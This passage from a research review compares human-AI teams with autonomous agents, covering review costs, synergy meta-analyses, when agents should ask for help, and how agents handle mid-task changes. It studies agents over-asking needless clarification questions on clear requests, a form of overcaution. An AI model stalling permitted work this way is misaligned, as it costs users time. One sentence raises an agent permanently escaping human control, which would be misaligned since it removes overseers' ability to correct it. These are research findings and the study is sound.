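The insurer can also choose to review only some claims. Suppose the better model's 96% is an average of 99% on routine claims, which make up nine tenths of the total, and 69% on unusual ones. If an employee reviews only the unusual claims and eliminates 60% of the failures among them, U rises from 88 to about 92. This supports Zou and colleagues' advice to consult people at critical points, provided that someone or something can tell which claims are unusual.

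### Deferral for some tasks

The priority claim looks reasonable for jobs in which agents often fail, failures are serious, and a person can prevent many of them with moderate effort. Medical diagnosis may be one such job if doctors reliably catch the agent's mistakes. The claim looks much weaker where agents rarely fail, failures do little harm, or a computer can check the work. The model gives a different h* for each task, so it can't justify developing human-agent systems first as a general rule.

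It also gives developers a reason to keep improving autonomous agents. If a better model, rather than an employee, raised the insurer's success rate from 80% to 92%, U would be 76 instead of 61, ignoring the price of the model. Zou and colleagues expect h* to fall as AI improves, but it will fall only if developers make agents better at working alone.

### What the model leaves out

An insurer that chooses its own h* may count only its own losses. Suppose a wrong decision costs the insurer $200 and the claimant $1,500. Zou and colleagues include costs to society in C_e, so L should be $1,700, which makes reviewing the better model's decisions worthwhile. An insurer that counted only its own $200 would drop the review. Businesses could therefore adopt autonomy sooner than is optimal under Zou and colleagues' model, unless the law or their customers make them pay for harm to others.

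Rare disasters are easy to miss when estimating L. Suppose 999 in 1,000 failures cost the insurer 200 dollars each, and the other costs 2 million because the agent sends the customer database to a stranger. The true average is about 2,200 dollars. A trial of 1,000 claims with the better model would produce about 40 failures, with only a 4% chance of including the disaster, so the insurer would probably estimate L at 200 dollars, an eleventh of its true value. An average is also a poor guide when a single loss could destroy the company or when nobody can reverse the harm. An extreme example is an agent permanently escaping human control, which Mitchell and colleagues fear might happen.

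Human involvement is sometimes part of what makes a result valuable, but the formula counts it only as a cost and a way to prevent errors. The Riemann proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct its ideas for themselves, which will probably take years. If understanding is one of the goals of mathematics, V depends on how much people take part. But people could work to understand the proof after the machine has finished, so this goal doesn't require them to help find it.

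People may also lose skills they no longer practise, which would make them worse reviewers. Margondai and colleagues describe a study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the share of examinations without AI in which the doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The evidence is disputed, partly because the patients in the two periods differed. Two reviews of classroom experiments also found that calculators improved students' skills, so technology doesn't always have this effect. The doctors in the colonoscopy study were working with AI and had not been replaced by it, so collaboration could lead to lost skills as well as autonomy.

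Finally, a review can lower the success rate if the reviewer introduces more errors than they correct. The loss from review then grows with the stakes. If review reduces the success rate from 97% to 96%, it costs the insurer 18 dollars per claim when L is 200, and 116 dollars when L is 10,000. This is a realistic possibility, because Margondai and colleagues conclude that simply combining people with AI often produces worse results than the stronger of the two working alone.

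## Whether people and agents do better together than alone

A team of a person and an AI system shows human augmentation if it does better than the person alone, and synergy if it does better than either the person or the AI alone. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2024 trial in which physicians reasoned through diagnostic cases. Physicians who used GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If the physicians with GPT-4 had scored 85%, the trial would have shown strong augmentation but not synergy, because GPT-4 alone would still have scored higher.

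If the case for prioritizing human-agent teams over autonomous agents rests on performance, it requires synergy, meaning that the team does better than either the person or the agent alone. Evidence that AI makes people better at their jobs doesn't support that case, because it doesn't compare the team with the agent alone. A company could accept the evidence and still decide to leave the people out. The team also has to beat the person alone, since otherwise the only reason to use an agent would be to save time or money. Zou and colleagues have other reasons for involving people, such as accountability, that don't depend on performance.

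### What hundreds of experiments found

The broadest evidence comes from meta-analysis, which uses statistics to combine the results of many experiments. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) presents a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and keep up to date. The agents started with 1,759 papers from two databases and twelve earlier reviews, then followed citations until they had 15,495. They screened the abstracts, read the papers that passed, and extracted results from the 420 that met the criteria. Each paper had to be in English, be peer-reviewed, and report how well people did a task both alone and with generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code.

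These papers yielded 1,955 effect sizes, or measured differences between two conditions. Vaccaro and colleagues express each one as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how spread out the scores are), with a correction for small samples. This puts results in different units, such as essay marks and completion times, on the same scale.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), a result called augmentation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70% of people without it. Only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI alone. Across their 171 effect sizes, the team did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.35), so these experiments did not find synergy.

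The same researchers had found this pattern in 2024, in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that mostly used older systems, such as programs that classify images. Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). According to Margondai and colleagues, teams outperformed the better of the two when that was the person (g = +0.46) and fell short when it was the AI (g = −0.54). Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, add that teams had performance losses when making decisions but gains when creating something. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

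The 2026 analysis found that people gained most from AI when it was stronger than they were. This is compatible with the older result, because a weak performer has more to gain from a strong partner. AI assistance can therefore look most impressive when the AI would do better alone.

Teams did better by both standards when the person and the AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test. The studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways, and with so many comparisons, some will look significant by chance.

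Results also varied widely between experiments, and removing eight outliers shrank the average loss from −0.35 to −0.20. The comparison with the better solo score is demanding, because luck will sometimes have inflated that score and, in a workplace, nobody may know beforehand whether the person or the AI will do better. The figure for augmentation may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger effects, which can happen when journals publish successes more readily than failures. The AI agents may also have missed or misread papers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI agent agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading.

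Little of this evidence is about multi-step agents. The database searches used terms such as "large language model" and "Midjourney" but no term for agents, and Vaccaro and colleagues don't report results for agents separately from chatbots. Their criteria also exclude several prominent tests of agents working with people, because those tests use simulated users or don't measure how well people do alone.

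### Why adding a person can lower the score

When a question has one right answer, a team can go wrong by trusting the wrong partner. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 people answer 3,957 questions that involved facts, reasoning, or spotting deception and unsafe plans. They combined three people's answers to each question and compared them with those of Sonnet, one of Anthropic's Claude models.

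| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| AI wrong | 12.7% | 22.0% |

Alone, the people got 62.5% right and Sonnet got 65.3%. A team that always picked the right answer when either had it would score 78.0%. But a real team doesn't know whom to believe. Suppose it follows the people in a share *f* of the cases where only they are right, and in a share *e* of the cases where only the AI is right. Then

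team accuracy = 65.3% + 12.7% × *f* − 15.5% × *e*

To beat Sonnet, the team needs *f* to be more than 1.2 times *e*. This gets harder as the AI's lead over people grows. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5-mini, which got 68.9% of the questions right, with people, who got 49.9%. The people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, which implies that the AI was right and the people wrong on about 28%. To do better than the AI, a team would need *f* to be more than three times *e*.

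Neither group of researchers found a good way to choose between the person's answer and the AI's. Xu and colleagues chose according to how confident each partner was, which raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, partners and confidence measures. Even with the best rule for each combination, chosen with hindsight, the teams averaged 0.3 points below the better partner. Confidence is useful only if it tracks accuracy. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) found that in image classification, gains rose from 2.1% to 5.8% as the partners differed more in how well their confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones.

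People were less useful as a check on the AI when they saw its suggestions. Shi and colleagues' participants correctly answered 37% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong when they didn't see its suggestions, but 21% when they saw up to three of its candidate answers. They did better on the questions that Sonnet got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't prove that the suggestions caused the drop.

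People still made better partners for an AI than another AI did. Sonnet and Google's Gemini tended to fail on the same questions, and their failures overlapped less with people's. But a partner can improve on the AI's answers only when the AI is wrong, so the room for synergy on such tasks shrinks as models improve.

A 2022 study found that people who conversed with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who continued beyond one exchange were less likely to answer correctly. They suggest that people simply answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy improves on the model alone only while people know things the model doesn't, so the 2022 result may have depended on what the model didn't know.

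*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports that in a tournament to predict how new ventures would fare, no pairing of a person and a model did better than the best model alone. But the people and models never worked together. The researchers combined their forecasts afterwards, so neither could revise a forecast in response to the other's.

### Agents with a person in the loop

In a multi-step task, besides choosing between two answers, the user can supply a missing fact, or fix one step and let the agent continue.

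In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) recruited 99 people with relevant expertise or a practical need for the work to collaborate with a GPT-4o agent on travel plans, the related-work sections of research papers, and data analysis, with 50 sessions for each task. The researchers compared each result with what an autonomous version of the agent produced from the same request. The joint result won in 86% of the travel sessions, 74% of the data sessions and 66% of the writing sessions.

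This shows that the teams beat the agent, but not that they achieved synergy, because nobody measured how well the participants would do alone. The participants also judged work they had helped to shape. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and a current agent would probably write a better travel plan without help. Someone would still have to tell it that a traveller hates museums.

Shao and colleagues also ran the tasks with simulated users and a limit of 30 steps. The GPT-4o agent delivered 87% of the travel plans when it worked alone, but only 74% with a simulated partner. Real participants finished every task. The plans delivered with simulated partners were better than those the agent delivered alone, scoring 0.67 out of 1 instead of 0.59. If an undelivered plan counts as zero, though, the teams averaged 0.49 and the agent alone 0.52.

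*CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) tested people and an agent, separately and together, on 27 tasks in a web browser. The agent proposes each step and carries it out after five seconds unless the user intervenes. Using GPT-4o, the agent completed 48% of the tasks alone, people completed 89% alone, and together they completed 95%. Users took an average of 1.1 steps per task with the agent, compared with 9.9 alone.

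These figures show both synergy and a large saving in effort, but the users were three of the paper's authors, and a difference of six percentage points on 27 tasks amounts to fewer than two tasks. The result also depended on the agent. With Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model that succeeded only 4% of the time alone, the team scored 81%, below the person alone. So a team can do worse than the person alone even when the person is much stronger than the agent, perhaps because a very poor agent is a distraction.

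*Magentic-UI* (2025) tried to separate the effects of a user's knowledge and intelligence. The agent attempted 162 questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, with help from one of two simulated users. One was a smarter model, and the other was no smarter than the agent but had extra information about the task. The paper reports that the agent did better with either user than alone, so information can help even when it comes from a partner who is no better at reasoning. Real users may get less out of the system. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports 16 failures in 31 attempts at three web tasks.

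In HAS-Bench, Wu and colleagues also used simulated people, comparing agents working alone with agents that had a simulated person as an equal partner. Across five models and six kinds of task, a partner raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 points. With GPT-4.1, success rose from 13% to 67% on research tasks but fell from 16% to 10% on airline bookings, a drop of two tasks. Llama-3.1-8B gained nothing overall because it couldn't use the help.

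The large gains partly reflect how Wu and colleagues built the test. They adapted the tasks so that a person's contribution would matter, for example by giving the simulated person facts that the agent couldn't see. This puts an agent working alone at a disadvantage, and some of the gain from collaboration comes from removing that disadvantage.

In coding and research tasks, they also tried having the simulated person volunteer relevant facts at a set point instead of waiting for the agent to ask. GPT-4.1's success rate rose further, from 52% to 64% in coding and from 67% to 70% in research. The change led to success on 27 tasks that the equal partners had failed, but to failure on 13 that they had solved, so even correct information can mislead an agent.

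### Experiments with real people that found synergy

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people in a classroom to manage a shop's stock in a computer game. Each period, players choose how much of a product to order. They lose sales if they order too little and pay more for storage if they order too much. A standard formula recommends an amount, but it works poorly when demand changes suddenly. The scores below are based on profit.

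| Who makes the decision | Score |
|---|---|
| The formula alone | 0.376 |
| A person who sees the formula's advice | 0.466 |
| An LLM that sees the formula's advice | 0.482 |
| An LLM that sees the formula's advice and gets a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| A person who sees the advice of both the formula and the LLM | 0.534 |

People who saw both kinds of advice scored about 10% higher than the person or the LLM working separately, whichever did better. People working without the LLM still had the formula, so the experiment measures what an LLM adds to ordinary practice rather than to an unaided person. Letting the LLM decide the orders with occasional human guidance, the setting closest to supervising an autonomous agent, worked no better than leaving the LLM alone.

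The participants seem to have succeeded through judgment rather than private knowledge. Some orders in the game never arrived, and the LLM sometimes kept counting them as incoming stock. Participants noticed and ordered more. They also reacted when demand jumped and anticipated seasonal demand for a blazer.

An average like this can suggest synergy even if no team of a person and the AI outscores its better member. Suppose the AI scores 50, half the people score 40 alone and the other half score 60. The weaker half copy the AI and score 50, while the stronger half ignore it and still score 60. The teams then average 55, while the AI alone and the people alone each average 50.

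Baek and colleagues couldn't directly check whether each person did better with the LLM's advice than both the person and the LLM would have done alone, because each participant played each product only once, either with the advice or without it. Instead they compared the two groups. Suppose that for 70% of the people without advice, the better of their own score and the LLM's is below some level. If only 40% of the people with advice score below that level, then at least 30% of people must have done better with the advice than both they and the LLM would have done alone. By this method, at least 30% to 60% of participants did so, depending on the product. The average gain for individuals was clearly positive for only one of the three products.

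*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, November 2026) found synergy even though the AI was stronger and every question was multiple choice. The data cover 667 people who answered questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a model. People got 55.5% right alone and GPT-4o got 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They changed a wrong answer to a right one on an estimated 29% of questions and did the reverse on 9%. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they weren't simply copying its answers.

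Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an older experiment with 1,621 people. Some answered alone, and others received an AI's advice and explanations but couldn't reply. Those with advice did better than those who answered alone only on questions the AI got right, and they did worse on every question it got wrong. Being able to ask questions and object may therefore matter, though the two experiments also differed in their tasks and models.

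### When collaboration wins

One explanation for the conflicting results is that collaboration helps when the user has information or preferences that the agent lacks, and hurts when the task has one right answer and the AI is stronger. The studies with real people only partly fit this explanation.

| Study | Stronger alone | Person has private information? | Result for the team |
|---|---|---|---|
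| Shao and colleagues | Not measured | Yes | Usually beat the agent |
| Ou and colleagues, GPT-4o | Person | Little | 6 points above the person |
| Ou and colleagues, Llama | Person | Little | 8 points below the person |
| Baek and colleagues | About equal | Little | 10% above the better of the two |
| Riedl and Weidmann, GPT-4o | AI | Little | Above the AI |
| Xu and colleagues | AI | Little | 0.4 points above the AI |
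| Diagnosis trial with GPT-4 | AI | Little | 16 points below the AI |

Collaboration plausibly helps when the user has information the agent lacks, and the simulated tests support this. But the comparison is often unfair to the autonomous agent, which receives only a short request while the collaborative agent can draw on everything the user knows. A fairer test would let the user spend a few minutes writing down all the relevant facts before the autonomous agent starts. If that removed most of the difference, it would suggest briefing agents better rather than working alongside them. Talking to the agent during the task would then matter mainly when users work out what they want along the way.

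A stronger AI usually makes synergy harder, as the 2024 meta-analysis found, but Riedl and Weidmann's participants achieved it anyway. Conversation can't fully explain their result, since the physicians in the diagnosis trial could also converse with GPT-4 and did not achieve synergy. Synergy requires the person to correct the AI more often than they lead it into error. Private information makes this easier, but so does noticing a problem, such as an order that never arrived.

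This evidence gives the priority claim some support where users hold knowledge that agents need, but much less where the AI clearly outperforms people and the answer doesn't depend on the user. The agent studies here used models from 2024 and 2025, which often failed at least half the tasks when working alone, and better agents would leave less for a partner to correct.

Riedl and Weidmann's results are also relevant to Zou and colleagues' proposal to measure progress by how well systems work with people. GPT-4o's accuracy was 32 percentage points higher than Llama-3.1-8B's when the models worked alone, but only about six points higher when each worked with a person. A developer who tested the models only on their own would greatly overestimate how much the choice between them mattered to users.

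## Who does what, and when the agent should ask

In the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues collected, teams did better when the person and the AI took different parts of the job. Someone still has to decide who takes which part. While working, the agent must also repeatedly choose whether to continue alone or ask the person.

### Grounds for dividing the work

Designers can divide work based on skill, who has the necessary information, how serious an error would be, how easily someone can check the result, and what people want to keep doing themselves.

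When work is divided by skill, a party that is better at every task should spend its limited time where it improves the result most. Suppose the transport analyst writes better code and better prose than the agent but has only one hour. Writing the program would take the whole hour and only slightly improve on the agent's version, while spending the hour interpreting the results would improve the report a lot. The analyst should interpret the results and leave the code to the agent.

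Some parts of a job depend on information that only the user has. In their survey, Zou and colleagues give login credentials, payment details and constraints as examples. The user can sometimes provide this information and let the agent do the work. An agent that has been told the budget can do the shopping, for example, although the user may prefer to enter the card number personally.

Errors matter most when the work is hard to check. An agent can safely draft an analyst's letter to the mayor, because the analyst can read it in two minutes. It should ask for approval before sending the letter, because that can't be undone. But the analyst has good reason to take part in estimating how many car journeys free buses prevented. A mistake there could mislead the whole city, and a reader can't tell from the finished number whether it is right.

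Even as agents improve, people may also want to keep work that an agent does well, because they enjoy it, their job depends on it, or they think the decision should be theirs.

### What workers want to keep

For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The workers rated 844 tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of their jobs, such as a credit analyst's study of a borrower's financial statements. For each task, they said how much they wanted AI to do it completely for them and how much collaboration with AI it would need. Fifty-two AI experts, at least two per task, rated what agents could do at the time.

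The question about collaboration used Shao and colleagues' Human Agency Scale, which runs from H1 (the agent works alone) through H3 (an equal partnership) to H5 (the agent needs a person throughout). A higher level isn't meant to be better. Developers can use the levels to decide what to build, since an agent for H3 tasks, unlike one for H1 tasks, has to communicate and coordinate with people.

Workers leaned towards full automation for 46% of the tasks, even after the survey asked them to think about losing their jobs and how much they enjoyed the work. The most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work. They were somewhat less keen to give up tasks they enjoyed or feared losing. In arts, design and media, they leaned towards automation for only 17% of tasks. One participant there wanted "No content creation" from AI, but did want it to make the workflow less tedious.

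Shao and colleagues combined the workers' wishes with the experts' ratings to sort the tasks into four zones.

| | Agents can do it | Agents can't do it yet |
|---|---|---|
| Workers want it automated | "Green light" | Research opportunity |
| Workers don't want it automated | "Red light" | Low priority |

Workers' wishes for automation correlated only weakly with its feasibility (0.17). Shao and colleagues also matched the tasks with start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator, and 41% of the matches fell in the two zones where workers didn't want automation, which they call a mismatch. But the number of start-ups per task was about the same in all four zones, so the investor seems to have ignored workers' wishes rather than gone against them.

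On the Human Agency Scale, workers and experts chose the same level for 27% of tasks. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary for 47.5% of tasks, and less for about a quarter. Equal partnership was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. The experts put 16 occupations mostly at H1, including computer programmers and travel agents.

The survey does not show how much of this gap reflects what workers want, because it asked how much collaboration would be *needed* to complete the task effectively. Someone who chose H3 may have wanted a partnership or may only have doubted that AI could manage alone. When workers described how they imagined using AI, 28% voiced some concern. Of those, 45% mentioned distrust of its accuracy, while only 16% mentioned its lack of human qualities, a category that included losing creative control. More accurate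 agents could ease the distrust without easing concerns about creative control.

At least one of the experts' ratings is out of date. The experts put only two occupations mostly at H5, aerospace engineers and mathematicians, but by October 2026 OpenAI's system was solving open mathematical problems from a single prompt. A division of work based on what agents can't do therefore needs frequent revision.

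### Who decides in Claude Code sessions

Usage data show how people divide the work when they can choose. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each transcript and judged whether the user or Claude had made each one. It separated planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, from execution decisions, such as which files to change. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

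In a typical session, the user sent about four prompts, and Claude took around ten actions in response to each. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when users made most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

The model also rated each user's expertise in the task, which is different from skill at programming. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can say exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notice when it gets an unusual case wrong. A novice's prompt typically led to five actions and an expert's to 12, so the people who knew most about a task delegated more of it at a time.

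Much of that difference comes from the kinds of work experts do. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the work, the user's occupation, the month and the model, each of the four steps from novice to expert added about 9% to the number of actions. That compounds to about 41%, compared with 140% before the adjustment.

Users with more expertise also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user achieved their goal and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level and above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without having produced any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for the others. Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, the verified success rate was 34% for people in software jobs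 and 29% for everyone else.

These results fit a division of labor in which people contribute knowledge of the problem and the agent does the technical work. They don't prove that expertise causes success, because both were rated from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round, so a session that went badly could have made its user look like a novice. Anthropic also left out sessions without a user present, which are a substantial share of the total and in which people presumably make fewer of the decisions.

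### When help would change the outcome

An agent that can ask for help needs a way to decide when to ask. A common method is to estimate the risk of failure and ask whenever it passes a threshold. But a high risk of failure doesn't mean that help would lower it.

Suppose the agent working on the bus report gets stuck in one of two ways. In case A, it can't tell why the passenger counts jump in 2022, but the analyst knows about the new counters. In case B, nobody recorded the counts for the most important months, so the analyst can't supply them. In both cases, if the agent carries on alone, its estimate has an 80% chance of being wrong. Let a correct estimate be worth 1, a wrong one −1 and stopping without an estimate 0, and subtract 0.05 for the analyst's time if the agent asks a question. An answer would raise the chance of a correct estimate to 90% in case A but leave it at 20% in case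 B.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of failure without help | 80% | 80% |
| Carry on alone | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.60 | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.60 |
| Ask | 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.05 = **0.75** | 0.2 − 0.8 − 0.05 = −0.65 |
| Stop | 0 | **0** |

The agent should ask in case A and stop in case B. A rule based only on the risk of failure can't do both, because the risk is the same in both cases. If the two cases are equally common, an agent that always asks gets 0.05 on average, one that always stops gets 0, and one that chooses correctly gets 0.375.

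Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how much this matters in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores through text commands. Ordinary records include only the result of the option the agent took, so the researchers replayed the agent to the same point several times to try all three options, which were letting it continue, handing the task to an expert planning program, and stopping. They scored the results much as in the example, with a small extra penalty for each step. They then trained simple programs to choose among the three options using only what was known at that point. A program's regret is the best option's score minus the score of the option it chose.

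A program trained to predict failure had an average regret of 0.51. When Zhang and colleagues trained it to predict the score after a handover instead, using the same inputs and learning method, its average regret fell to 0.09. The difference arose because cases like A and B were both common. When the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best 46% of the time and stopping was best 48%.

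More accurate probabilities wouldn't solve this. Calibration adjusts a score so that, for instance, tasks with a predicted risk of 80% fail 80% of the time. It doesn't change how the tasks are ranked, so a threshold can still only split them into the same groups. When Zhang and colleagues calibrated the agent's own confidence score, its calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but the regret didn't change.

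The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, acting on predicted failure gave a regret of 0.42, and Zhang and colleagues' best method lowered it to 0.39. On HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, regret fell from 0.44 to 0.42, which could be chance. The "help" in these tests was only the same model trying again. When the researchers replaced it with the correct answer, the gain on GSM8K grew from 0.03 to 0.13, so weak help seems to have been the problem there. The gain on HotpotQA barely changed, perhaps because the risk of failure already contained most of the information the program needed.

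They also ran a live test on 300 new household tasks, with the stronger model GPT-5.4 as the helper. The program that had learned from the results of handovers called for help on 35% of tasks, and 45% succeeded. The one that acted on predicted failure called for help on 48%, and 37% succeeded. Even the better program scored an average of 0.02, compared with −0.01 for stopping at the very start. The agents were small models that completed only 24% of the tasks alone, and each failure lowered the score by as much as a success raised it.

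All the helpers were programs, not people. A researcher can call on a program from the same point as often as they like, but people take time, get bored and remember the last attempt. A developer who wanted to train an agent to ask people would therefore have far less data. That may still be enough, because in another of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a quarter of the extra trials produced 92% of the gain.

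### Asking too much

An agent can also ask about things that are already clear. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) gave models a one-line request, such as to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and a list of three items, and required them to choose an item or ask one question. Each request was used twice with the same wording, once when only one item matched and any question was needless, and once when the request was ambiguous and a question was appropriate.

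Zavattari and colleagues write that the models they studied asked needless questions on 82% to 93% of the clear requests, but that range fits only four of the five (Qwen2.5-3B, gemma-2-2b, OLMo-3-7B and Mistral-Nemo-12B). The fifth, Phi-4, asked on about 36%. These figures don't describe language models in general. All five models are small, and the researchers picked them from 13 candidates because the study required models that sometimes asked needlessly and sometimes acted. Three of the rejected models asked every time, and two hardly ever asked, even when the request was ambiguous.

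Zavattari and colleagues tested whether the models asked needless questions because they misread clear requests as ambiguous. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In four of the five models, the probe could identify a request as clear even when the model was about to ask about it. Only Phi-4's needless questions coincided with signs of uncertainty. Making the other four better at detecting ambiguity would probably not reduce their needless questions.

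Telling Qwen not to ask unnecessary questions made things slightly worse in all three trials. Altering the model's internal activity just before it replied, but only when the probes indicated that the request was clear and the model was about to ask, reduced failures from 86–95 to 16–24 in 200 tests. The model still asked nearly all of its appropriate questions, though it also acted on two to four more ambiguous requests in every hundred. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the task, since sending the wrong draft to a client is worse than asking an unnecessary question.

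Fine-tuning on corrected examples was less predictable. When Zavattari and colleagues trained all the layers of the four models other than Qwen, needless questions fell sharply and appropriate ones survived in nine of ten trials. On Qwen, the same training also removed 11 to 14 of about 100 appropriate questions. Training only a few layers worked well on Qwen but made gemma stop asking questions altogether, which tests using only clear requests would not have revealed.

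Another fault, with a much simpler cause, was that three models often asked a question, received the answer and then asked again. The software gave the agent the answer without a record of its question. When the software included the question in the next prompt, the repetition stopped completely in the two models that Zavattari and colleagues checked.

An agent can ask too many questions, even relevant ones. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask about incomplete software requests before work begins. The model matched GPT-5's score of about 37% while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Further questions often didn't improve the results or made them worse, because they filled the prompt with irrelevant information. A simulated user answered the questions, so the study doesn't show how many a real user would tolerate.

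### Training an agent to collaborate

The usual ways of training a chatbot reward each reply separately. A question looks like a poor reply by that standard, because it doesn't solve anything yet. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a reply for what happens later in the conversation. Their method has five steps:

1. They take tasks with a known good result, such as a published article or a coding problem with tests. A second model plays the user and knows the goal, which the model in training doesn't see.
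2. Partway through a conversation, the model in training writes several possible replies.
3. The simulated user responds to each one, and the conversation continues for a few turns.
4. Each of these conversations gets a score: task success, minus a penalty for the amount of text, plus another model's rating of how engaging the exchange was.
5. The average score becomes the reward for the original reply, and training makes replies with higher rewards more likely.

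One simulated user wanted a program that splits a text file into words. The untrained model wrote one that also deleted punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested, and its final program was still wrong after corrections. The trained model first asked which options the user wanted, and its program passed every test.

The trained model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, solved 13% of the coding problems, while the original solved 11% when prompted to ask questions. On mathematics, the figures were 16.5% and 12.5%. In a study of 201 people writing short documents, satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and the work took 10.4% less time.

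Training also made the model ask more needless questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous requests, up from 16%, but answered only 72% of clear requests directly, down from 90%. If a needless question and a missed one are equally bad, the trained model does better only when more than a third of requests are ambiguous. One possible cause is the engagement rating, which could reward a question whether or not the user's answer was useful.

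An earlier method, ReHAC, charges for the user's time directly. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model-based Human-Agent Collaboration for Complex Task Solving*, trained a model to decide at each step whether a person or the agent should act. The reward was

R = T − λC

where T is the score for the task, C is the number of times a person steps in, and λ is the price of each intervention. If λ is 0.1 and the task score runs from 0 to 1, calling on a person is worthwhile only if it raises the score by more than 0.1. When Feng and colleagues raised λ, the model called on people less often and the task scores fell.

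Both methods can use a language model in place of a person, so it matters how well the model imitates one. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people compare them. When the simulator was a model that had only been told to play a user, people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one 51% of the time, no better than chance. When the simulator had learned from real users' messages, they preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time.

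CollabLLM's simulator was also a model told to play a user, yet real people liked the result. The two studies used different models and rewards, so they don't contradict each other, but success with a simulated user doesn't guarantee success with people. On a benchmark of real requests, Suh and colleagues found the largest difference between the two kinds of simulator in creative writing and no clear difference in mathematics or coding. A realistic simulated user seems to matter most when the right answer depends on what the user wants.

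### When users change their minds

Users also speak up without being asked, sometimes to change the task. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, built from 165 web tasks, to test how agents handle such changes. The agent starts with a request that is incomplete, partly wrong or too specific. More than halfway through, a message adds a requirement, corrects a mistake or withdraws a condition. When the message added a requirement, success ranged from about 23% for Mistral Large 3 to about 55% for Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the six models. Agents that recovered usually did so within ten actions.

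A typical failure was to acknowledge the message but carry on with the old plan. In one task, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user specified a different starting point. The agent left the old starting point in the map's search box and reported times for the wrong route. Similarly, telling the bus report's agent about the new counters would do little good if the agent changed the text but left the old trend in the chart.

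In a harder version, the necessary information arrived in up to three messages. The table shows how often three of the models succeeded.

| Model | No message | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5% | 21% | 36% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5% | 12% | 21% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3% | 12% | 13% | 14% |

Each message contained something the agent needed, so an agent that received fewer messages was missing part of the task. The rising figures therefore don't mean that interruptions are good for agents. Given the same information, Opus kept improving with each message, while Mistral gained almost nothing after the first. All of these models date from 2025, and current ones may well do better. The comparison is with agents that never received the messages, not with agents that had the full request from the start, so the figures don't measure how much a user loses by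 remembering something late.

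## How people oversee working agents, and how well

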